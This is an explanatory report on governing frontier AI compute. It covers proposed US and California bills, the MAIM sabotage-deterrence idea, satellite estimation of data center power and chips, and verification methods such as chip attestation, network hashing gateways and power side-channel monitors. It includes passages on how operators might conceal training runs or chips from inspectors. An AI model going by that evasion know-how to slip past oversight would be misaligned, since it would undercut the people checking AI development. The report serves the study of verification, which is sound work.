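Suppose CAISI allowed each developer to double its compute once a year. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors in two successive estimates were independent, a site that had exactly doubled could easily appear to have grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2. Developers also rent capacity at many sites and share some of them with other customers. CAISI would therefore need company records and cloud contracts, and its evaluators inside the companies would be well placed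 to ask for them.

Such a limit would slow progress without stopping it. World AI compute has been growing about 3.3 times a year, and better algorithms provide a further threefold gain, for combined growth of about ten times a year. If compute only doubled each year and algorithms improved as before, combined growth would still be sixfold. Multiplying two separate trends gives only a rough guide, but it shows why a regulator might want to limit capabilities as well as inputs.

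Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. At the recent growth rate, the world would have about six times as much AI compute by then.

The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes this as authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An earlier bipartisan bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Both powers apply to models, so a data center could stay open and run something else. Neither would stop people outside US jurisdiction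 from running copies of the weights they already have.

Of the other federal proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both it and the MONITOR Act would leave the testing to independent verification organizations. Congress has passed none of these bills, and Hashim and colleagues count one Republican backer across the three main ones. Separately, a White House task force on AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

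California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, is more explicit about compute. It would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The state's Office of Emergency Services could set compute limits and delay internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options.

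Mowshowitz describes the bill's main limits as proportional, with research allowed only a certain share of a company's compute. A company could then double its research compute by doubling its total compute, provided it found enough customers for the rest. That would make the rule easier for builders of large data centers to accept, but it would slow progress less while the buildout continues. The bill also allows for limits on the speed of capability growth and possibly absolute limits. Mowshowitz endorses it, but says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it poorly or too aggressively.

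Compliance with a proportional limit depends on how companies label their work, and the labels can overlap because a conversation with a customer can become training data. An auditor who knew the exact number of chips at every site would still need job records to check how much compute went to each kind of work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint that requires no agreement between rivals. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals, either by dominating them or by losing control of the system, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

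*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already in a standoff in which any state that seeks to dominate AI risks having its projects sabotaged by rivals. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a rival could attack power plants or the data centers themselves. To lower the risk of a wider war, the paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centers far from cities and accept some inspection. Separately, it recommends that governments track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and other hostile groups.

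Huge campuses suit this plan because an attacker can find them and they depend on exposed cooling and power equipment. Knowing when to attack is harder. A foreign government would have to judge, probably from stolen information, whether a particular project was close to superintelligence, and a wrong guess could start a war. Under a treaty, an inspector with the same suspicion could ask to see the records.

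Destroying one site might not set a developer back much. If OpenAI had lost the whole Abilene campus around the end of 2025, it would have kept about 85% of its compute. The developer would also still have any copies of the weights it had saved elsewhere. A rival would have to hit several sites, or find a cyberattack that worked across all of them.

In March 2026 Iran showed that data centers can become military targets. After a major US and Israeli assault on the country, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. In a statement carried by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power.

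The strikes took down two of the three availability zones in AWS's Emirates region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Availability zones are groups of data centers kept separate so that one failure does not affect the others. Tom's Hardware, citing the data center standards body Uptime Institute, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted roughly 60 AWS services, and Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

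The attack is good evidence that drones can disable a commercial data center and that a state will use them to do so, but it is weak evidence for MAIM. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. Its targets were also within reach of its drones, whereas the five largest AI sites are all in the United States. The United States is a nuclear power and would probably treat a strike on Memphis or Abilene as an act of war. MAIM works only if a government believes its rivals would carry out such a strike, and it might doubt that they would. Covert cyberattacks are more plausible, but the Gulf strikes do not show whether those would work.

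The strikes also give owners a reason to protect their sites by spreading them out, hardening them or putting them underground. Any of these would hinder inspectors as well as attackers. MAIM and a negotiated halt both work better when data centers are visible, but an owner who fears an attack has more reason to hide one than an owner who expects an inspection.

### Requirements compared

All three plans require someone to know what the chips are being used for, and the size of a site reveals little about that. The plans differ more in how much they depend on knowing where the chips are. MIRI's treaty depends on finding even small groups of chips anywhere in the world, while most of the US bills could work without a map of data centers if developers reported honestly. The table lists the minimum each plan needs to work as its supporters intend.

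| Requirement | Negotiated halt | Monitoring or slower growth | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | Every group of chips above 16 H100e, in every country | Little for reporting rules; more to catch developers who fail to report | Rivals' main AI sites, precisely enough to attack them |
| Count | Nearly all existing chips and all new ones | Each covered developer's compute, measured repeatedly if growth is limited | A rough estimate of each rival's capacity |
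| Identify the controller | The owner and the state responsible for each site | The developer, even when it rents its chips | The state behind the project |
| See the use | Training or inference, size of run and methods used | Size of training runs, results of safety tests and, for some rules, the share of compute spent on research | Whether a project is close to superintelligence |
| Stop it | Inspectors on site, with sanctions or stronger measures against violators | A legal order that the company obeys | A cyberattack or physical strike, and a rival willing to risk retaliation |
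| Keep it stopped | Monitoring and research limits, possibly for decades | Continuing audits and penalties, with limits revised as algorithms improve | Constant surveillance and a believable threat to attack again |

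## Finding and measuring large sites from outside

Anyone checking a company's claims about its data centers without the company's help has to rely on what is visible from outside and what the company has told others, such as a county planning office. Epoch AI does this for about a hundred sites and publishes its method and error estimates, which give a good idea of how much a determined outsider can learn.

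### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for sites with company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media. For example, Epoch learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers then looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

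Analysts use two kinds of satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images in which each pixel covers ten meters by ten on the ground, which is enough to see land clearing and new roofs. Epoch AI measured the Abilene campus at about 3.5 square kilometers, or about 35,000 of these pixels. A cooling fan is smaller than one pixel, so counting fans takes commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. These cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

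From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI distinguishes data centers by a combination of three features: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators, and an electrical substation. These features are less reliable outside the United States. For instance, substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors.

Permits fill some of the gaps. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Operators have often installed enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity can indicate its peak demand. This estimate is less reliable for the largest AI data centers, which increasingly have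 much less backup. Permits also describe plans, which may change, and many local governments don't put them online.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can draw. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Researchers then calculate:

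IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At one building in Google's Omaha data center, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using its model, Epoch AI estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Cooling capacity falls between IT power and facility power. For Google, Epoch AI usually takes facility power to be 1.2 times IT power, which would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.

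The model isn't always this accurate. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. But product specifications suggest that the real figure could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4 either way, is wider, but one estimate in five still falls outside it.

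Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The researchers could tell something was wrong because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might not have noticed a mistake that gave a plausible number.

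For this reason, Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. Its six estimates of facility power for Abilene, based on evidence including company reports, cooling equipment and chips, range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Epoch AI settled on 147. Across eight buildings, the lowest and highest estimates differ by about 400 megawatts.

### From megawatts to chips

Satellites can't see through roofs, which makes it much harder to work out how many chips a site has. Photographs taken before the roof goes on can help. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. However, the photographs don't show what will go in the racks.

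Companies sometimes disclose a site's chip count and power, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2. In a filing, it reported that the first cluster had 110,000 Nvidia processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so the cluster has roughly 278,000 H100e.

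Without a disclosed chip count, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the building's power. It first estimates which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then divides the building's IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the other equipment. For a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia B200s.

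A wrong guess about the chips can matter as much as an error in the power estimate. Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, Amazon's New Carlisle site about 1.27, and Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia about 2.1. The table applies these ratios to a hypothetical site with a measured IT power of 500 megawatts. The last column allows for the power estimate being off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

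| If the chips are like those at | IT power per H100e | Compute at 500 MW | Range with power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia) | 0.84 kW | 590,000 H100e | 420,000–830,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1.27 kW | 390,000 H100e | 280,000–550,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 2.1 kW | 240,000 H100e | 170,000–330,000 |

An observer who knew the site used Nvidia's latest chips could still only narrow its compute to a twofold range. If the observer could not tell Nvidia's chips from Amazon's, the range would be threefold, from 280,000 to 830,000 H100e. Inspectors could therefore check a cap on a site's power from outside much more easily than a cap on its compute.

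### Checking owners' claims

Early in 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, which was supposed to have 550,000 Nvidia chips, had reached a gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image published by Epoch AI showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks the cooling estimate could be off by at most a factor of two, so the site could have cooled no more than about 700 megawatts.

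Musk may have been describing the finished project. SpaceX's figures for the first cluster imply about 1.9 kilowatts of server power per chip, so 550,000 chips would draw roughly a gigawatt. Epoch AI's record for mid-January lists only the first cluster as running, at 239 megawatts. One large array of condensers was almost complete, and two more were under construction.

SpaceX's later disclosures broadly supported the images. They described a second cluster of 110,000 processors and then at least 220,000 more, and Epoch AI found enough new cooling equipment for each stage. By mid-June, the disclosed chips implied 946 megawatts of IT power. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts, and the power plants about 900. The three figures are within about 11% of each other, which is a good result for a site growing so quickly.

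The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna, a large data center company in the Middle East. In October 2024 Khazna said the 100-megawatt site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed the foundations still unfinished, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". By April it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

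Both companies had an incentive to exaggerate. Under a cap, an owner would want a site to look smaller, and there is less evidence about how well outsiders could measure it then. The closest cases involve gas turbines. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, Musk's company had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

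A similar dispute followed over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. Campaigners who sued in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The company may have added some between the counts. The turbines stood in the open, so these cases do not show that outsiders could find equipment an owner had tried to hide.

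The Federation of American Scientists concluded that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to monitoring a finished site or finding one without prior leads. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's image annotations, so it isn't a fully independent test. The study responds to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Evidence since then suggests they were too pessimistic about power but mostly right about chips.

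### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger was a harder test, because Epoch AI had no count of the installed chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern group had few cooling towers, and one of its buildings had no visible cooling equipment. Powerful AI chips need far more cooling than that, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably did not contain them. The other two groups had four apparently finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

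Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that these buildings were in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts" around them, a sign that the fans were turning. Three buildings showed signs of operating by August 2026, and they expected the fourth to open by December.

Outside images also can't show whether racks are empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore reduces the buildings' capacity using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding development zone, which leaves 170 megawatts in the three working buildings. The rate at Huawei's own buildings could be quite different.

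Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100e. This was about 7% of the 1.11 million H100e that Epoch AI then estimated for Colossus 2. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, which seemed plausible.

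The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of that range is about 13% of Colossus 2, so we can safely conclude that Horinger is far smaller. The estimate would be much less useful for enforcing a rule, because Horinger could be on either side of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, about 50,000 H100e.

The interval also depends on the assumption that the chips are Huawei's. If the buildings contained Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 megawatts could supply about 200,000 H100e, and the roofs would look the same. Nothing in the study suggests this, but a country could hide smuggled chips in a site that everyone already knew about.

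### What outside searches miss

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it tracked 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By July 2026 it tracked more than 60 sites with roughly 27% (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), and in September it tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Large campuses take far longer than two months to build, so most of the increase after July probably came from better searching.

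Progress has slowed since then. By December 3 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI had added about a dozen sites. World compute was also growing, so the researchers had to keep finding more sites to stop that share from falling. The 90% confidence interval is 30% to 79%, so between 21% and 70% of the world's AI compute could be outside the database.

Many of the missing chips are probably in mid-sized data centers. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of compute. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) compiles data on 403 facilities in the United States with an average capacity of 40 megawatts. Many of these serve ordinary cloud customers, but a 40-megawatt facility filled with chips as efficient as those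 at Colossus 2 would hold about 40,000 H100e.

The threshold in a rule therefore determines how useful satellite images are for enforcing it. A gigawatt campus is easy to spot. A cluster of 50,000 H100e needs about 42 megawatts of IT power with the same efficient chips, and hundreds of other buildings are similar. A cluster at the 16 H100e limit in MIRI's draft treaty might use 13 to 20 kilowatts, and a search of rooftops would not find it.

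Some larger clusters are also hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, though Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Smaller data centers can occupy part of an existing office or industrial building. An owner could also put AI chips in a few halls of an ordinary cloud data center, where an outsider would have trouble separating their power use from the rest of the building's.

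Finding a building doesn't always reveal who uses it, though a treaty inspector would at least know which country to ask. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100e, more than Horinger. But it lists ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

These problems are worse in countries with few public records. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, has mapped more than 1,000 facilities in China, used for AI and other purposes, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of that capacity and rents nearly all of it. It is a private company and does not publish the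 annual reports that American investors expect. Chinese builders also routinely finish 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, which gives outside observers less time to notice them.

Counting chips as they enter a country avoids the need to find every building. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Such estimates can show roughly how much a site-by-site search has missed, but both methods are likely to miss smuggled chips.

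ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's compute, both roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents. It describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggling and uncertainty about how much compute Chinese companies use remotely. If the figure is about right, Horinger and the VNET campus, two of the largest known sites in China, together hold only about 7% of the country's compute.

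### What governments could add

Governments could do better than Epoch AI by spending more. At a few thousand dollars per image, monthly images of 100 sites would cost a few million dollars a year. A government could also order utilities in its own country to identify their largest customers, which would reveal many mid-sized sites without satellites.

Radar and thermal satellites could help monitor sites abroad. Radar works at night and through cloud, which blocks ordinary images. Thermal cameras could help show whether a finished building is running. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal satellite that can distinguish features 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists expects this to be detailed enough to show useful heat patterns from data centers. Moving the cooling equipment indoors would be less effective at hiding a site from a thermal camera than from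 an ordinary one, because the heat still has to leave the building. However, analysts could learn little from a hot roof about which chips were underneath.

Intelligence agencies could help most by tracking the chips. They can recruit employees, intercept messages and follow shipments through the intermediaries that smugglers use. Remote access to chips may be easier to trace than smuggling. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers, whose governments could demand the customer records.

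Secret evidence is difficult to use in an international agreement. A government that accused another of hiding a data center might have to reveal an informant or what its satellites can see, and the accused could dismiss anything it wasn't allowed to see. Commercial satellite images avoid this problem because every party can buy the same picture. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyzes satellite images to help check that countries are keeping their nuclear commitments. A similar team for data centers could use commercial images to decide where to send inspectors, and intelligence agencies could suggest places to look.

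## Checking what the chips inside a site are doing

The racks in Colossus 2 would look the same to an inspector whether the chips were training a new model, serving customers or running experiments. Several companies share the site, so the chips may well be doing all of these at once. To enforce a rule that forbids some training and allows everything else, inspectors would need evidence about the computations themselves.

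Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that the owner has described its computing work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that the site did no other large-scale work, and that the owner has no hidden sites. Large, visible campuses help mostly with the last check. A strong check doesn't make up for a weak one, because a cheat would look for the weakest.

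Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, which are largely separate sources of evidence. In principle, each layer could cover all four checks on its own, and using several would provide backup. The table shows what each layer would involve.

| Layer | What it measures | Who must trust what | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and models a chip used | Inspectors trust the chip's designer, factory and software | Work on older chips or chips with security flaws | Basic versions exist, but probably not secure enough against a government |
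| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips, servers or racks | Both sides trust devices they have examined | Traffic on links without taps, or encrypted data without the key | Designs only; the strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signals | Inspectors trust their own sensors and a separate computer for analysis | Undeclared work smaller than the margin of error | Laboratory tests and simulations |
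| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Employees trust the program to protect them | Violations by a small, loyal group | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Employees' answers and whether they agree | The owner trusts interviewers to keep to agreed topics | Employees who lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Other countries trust the agency's findings | Well-guarded projects | Agencies already do this kind of work |

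### Records from the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Versions of two security features are already on the market. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing each other the data. With stronger versions of both, a chip could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model, and inspectors would not have to see the model. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

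Chip security is not yet good enough for these checks. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's chip security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The four largest cloud companies spent less than twice that in total in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals would also have to trust each other's suppliers. At Horinger, for example, American inspectors would rely on records made by Huawei's chips.

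A more ambitious version is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission. This would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, but whoever gave the permission could shut down another country's data centers. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

### Monitoring the network

Network taps would not rely on the AI chips' own security. But the fastest links between chips are often proprietary or packaged together with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign hardware before inspectors could tap all of them.

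*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the links between a data center and the outside world instead. A gateway device would compute a hash of all the data passing through, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. Later, inspectors could pick some hashes at random and have the owner send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. A passive splitter in the optical fiber would let the owner see everything the inspectors received.

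The number of random checks needed does not depend on how much traffic a site has:

Chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − share of false records)^(number of checks)

If 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to counting chips. SpaceX's disclosures imply that Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 processors. If 440 of them were missing, an inspector who checked 3,200 serial numbers at random would probably notice. Detecting the same missing share at a site twice the size would take no more checks.

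The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the site. It would not stop the work itself, and inspectors would have to make sure the site had no other outside connection. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built it, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A cruder approach is to limit the traffic between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, suggests grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and slow links between sets. The slow links could carry a chatbot's replies but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run.

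A rough calculation shows how much faster a cluster must send data when training a model than when generating text. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a busy cluster produces 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At four bytes per token, 128 chips would send out about a megabyte of text per second. At that rate, one exchange of updates for a model with 671 billion weights would take about 15 days. Formatting the text for streaming could increase the traffic about fiftyfold, and the exchange would then take seven hours at the higher rate. A large training run might need an exchange every five seconds. Scher and Thiergart think operators could limit data rates with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The limits would be less effective if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

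### Reading the power supply

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell what a chip was doing from its power use if a government was trying to hide it. Experiments in 2026 give some reason to be more optimistic.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of work that included 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. It was less reliable against some attempts to disguise the work.

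Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method, also on a single H200. The software learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, which inspectors would have to make on the owner's chips. If that recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a problem.

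The test model had only 168 million weights. At the same false alarm rate, a full-sized site with 440,000 processors would produce about 50,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, but Kimpson's test on one chip doesn't show how well that would work.

A single meter for the whole site would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from their power use. About once a second, the chips switch between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. Monthly electricity bills would not show this pattern, but a meter that takes two readings a second could. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs from five minutes of readings,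 with a 1% false alarm rate. Against the most effective concealment tested, it still caught at least 87% of runs over a day. In small tests, an operator concealing a run needed roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same result.

These results come from simulated sites, but some evidence from real data centers supports them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an earlier study of Microsoft's cloud that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. The simulation assumed that one job accounted for 90% of the chips' peak power. That might be true of a campus with a single developer, but several tenants' jobs would be harder to separate with one meter.

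Power readings are less useful for measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that readings alone set only a loose limit on how much work could be hidden, but that the limit is much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

Generating synthetic training data is inference, but it helps build the next model. Even with a perfect test for training, negotiators would still have to decide how a treaty should treat this work.

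### Staff, inspectors and cameras

The methods that rely on people need the least preparation. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many others, such as maintenance workers at the data centers. But a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and companies may need fewer researchers as AI does more of the work.

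Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could also begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stayed in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as ready to use, but notes that they are labor-intensive and cannot monitor a site continuously. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the other methods they reviewed need years of research and development.

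Inspectors would not have to examine every computer. Scher and Thiergart suggest defining certain models as AI chips, as US export controls do, and excluding other hardware. Governments might also exempt sites with few AI chips. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined government could link several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the limit for exemption might have to be low.

Auditors can do some checks by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes walkthroughs in which an auditor abroad tells someone at the data center where to point the camera. It rates the method as relatively established but relatively invasive. It also suggests that checks on exported chips could be a trial for wider AI agreements.

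Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. They expect that finding hidden chips will become impractical as dangerous models need less compute, but that monitoring chips in known sites should remain workable. If inspectors still had doubts about a site, the operator could cut its power and let them confirm that it stayed off. This is easy because all the chips are in one place. They do not assess the commercial obstacles to a shutdown, which would be considerable at a campus that cost $30 billion. An owner facing a shutdown would have good reason to accept more intrusive monitoring instead.

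### Tracking where chips are

Location tracking advanced more in 2026 than most other kinds of monitoring, largely because of efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove which chips they have and where those chips are. The software was optional at first and also reports power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool's records support audits by the US Commerce Department. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

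EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software estimates location partly from how long signals take to arrive. Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within a millisecond can be at most 100 kilometers away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Voltgrid News also reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

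Even if all 100,000 GPUs were as fast as those at Colossus 2, they would amount to about 250,000 H100e, less than 1% of the world's AI compute. The new requirement also doesn't cover the five largest sites, which are all American.

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

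*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed it, but it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act would help governments find chips that had left their declared sites, but it would not tell them what the chips were computing.

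### What large sites make easier

Concentrating compute in large sites reduces the work that inspectors have to repeat at each site. About a hundred sites hold nearly half of the world's AI compute, so a hundred teams of inspectors, one per site, could watch that share. Each site has one set of entrances to guard and relatively few outside links to monitor. Most data centers already have security cameras, but inspectors would need to protect any they relied on against tampering.

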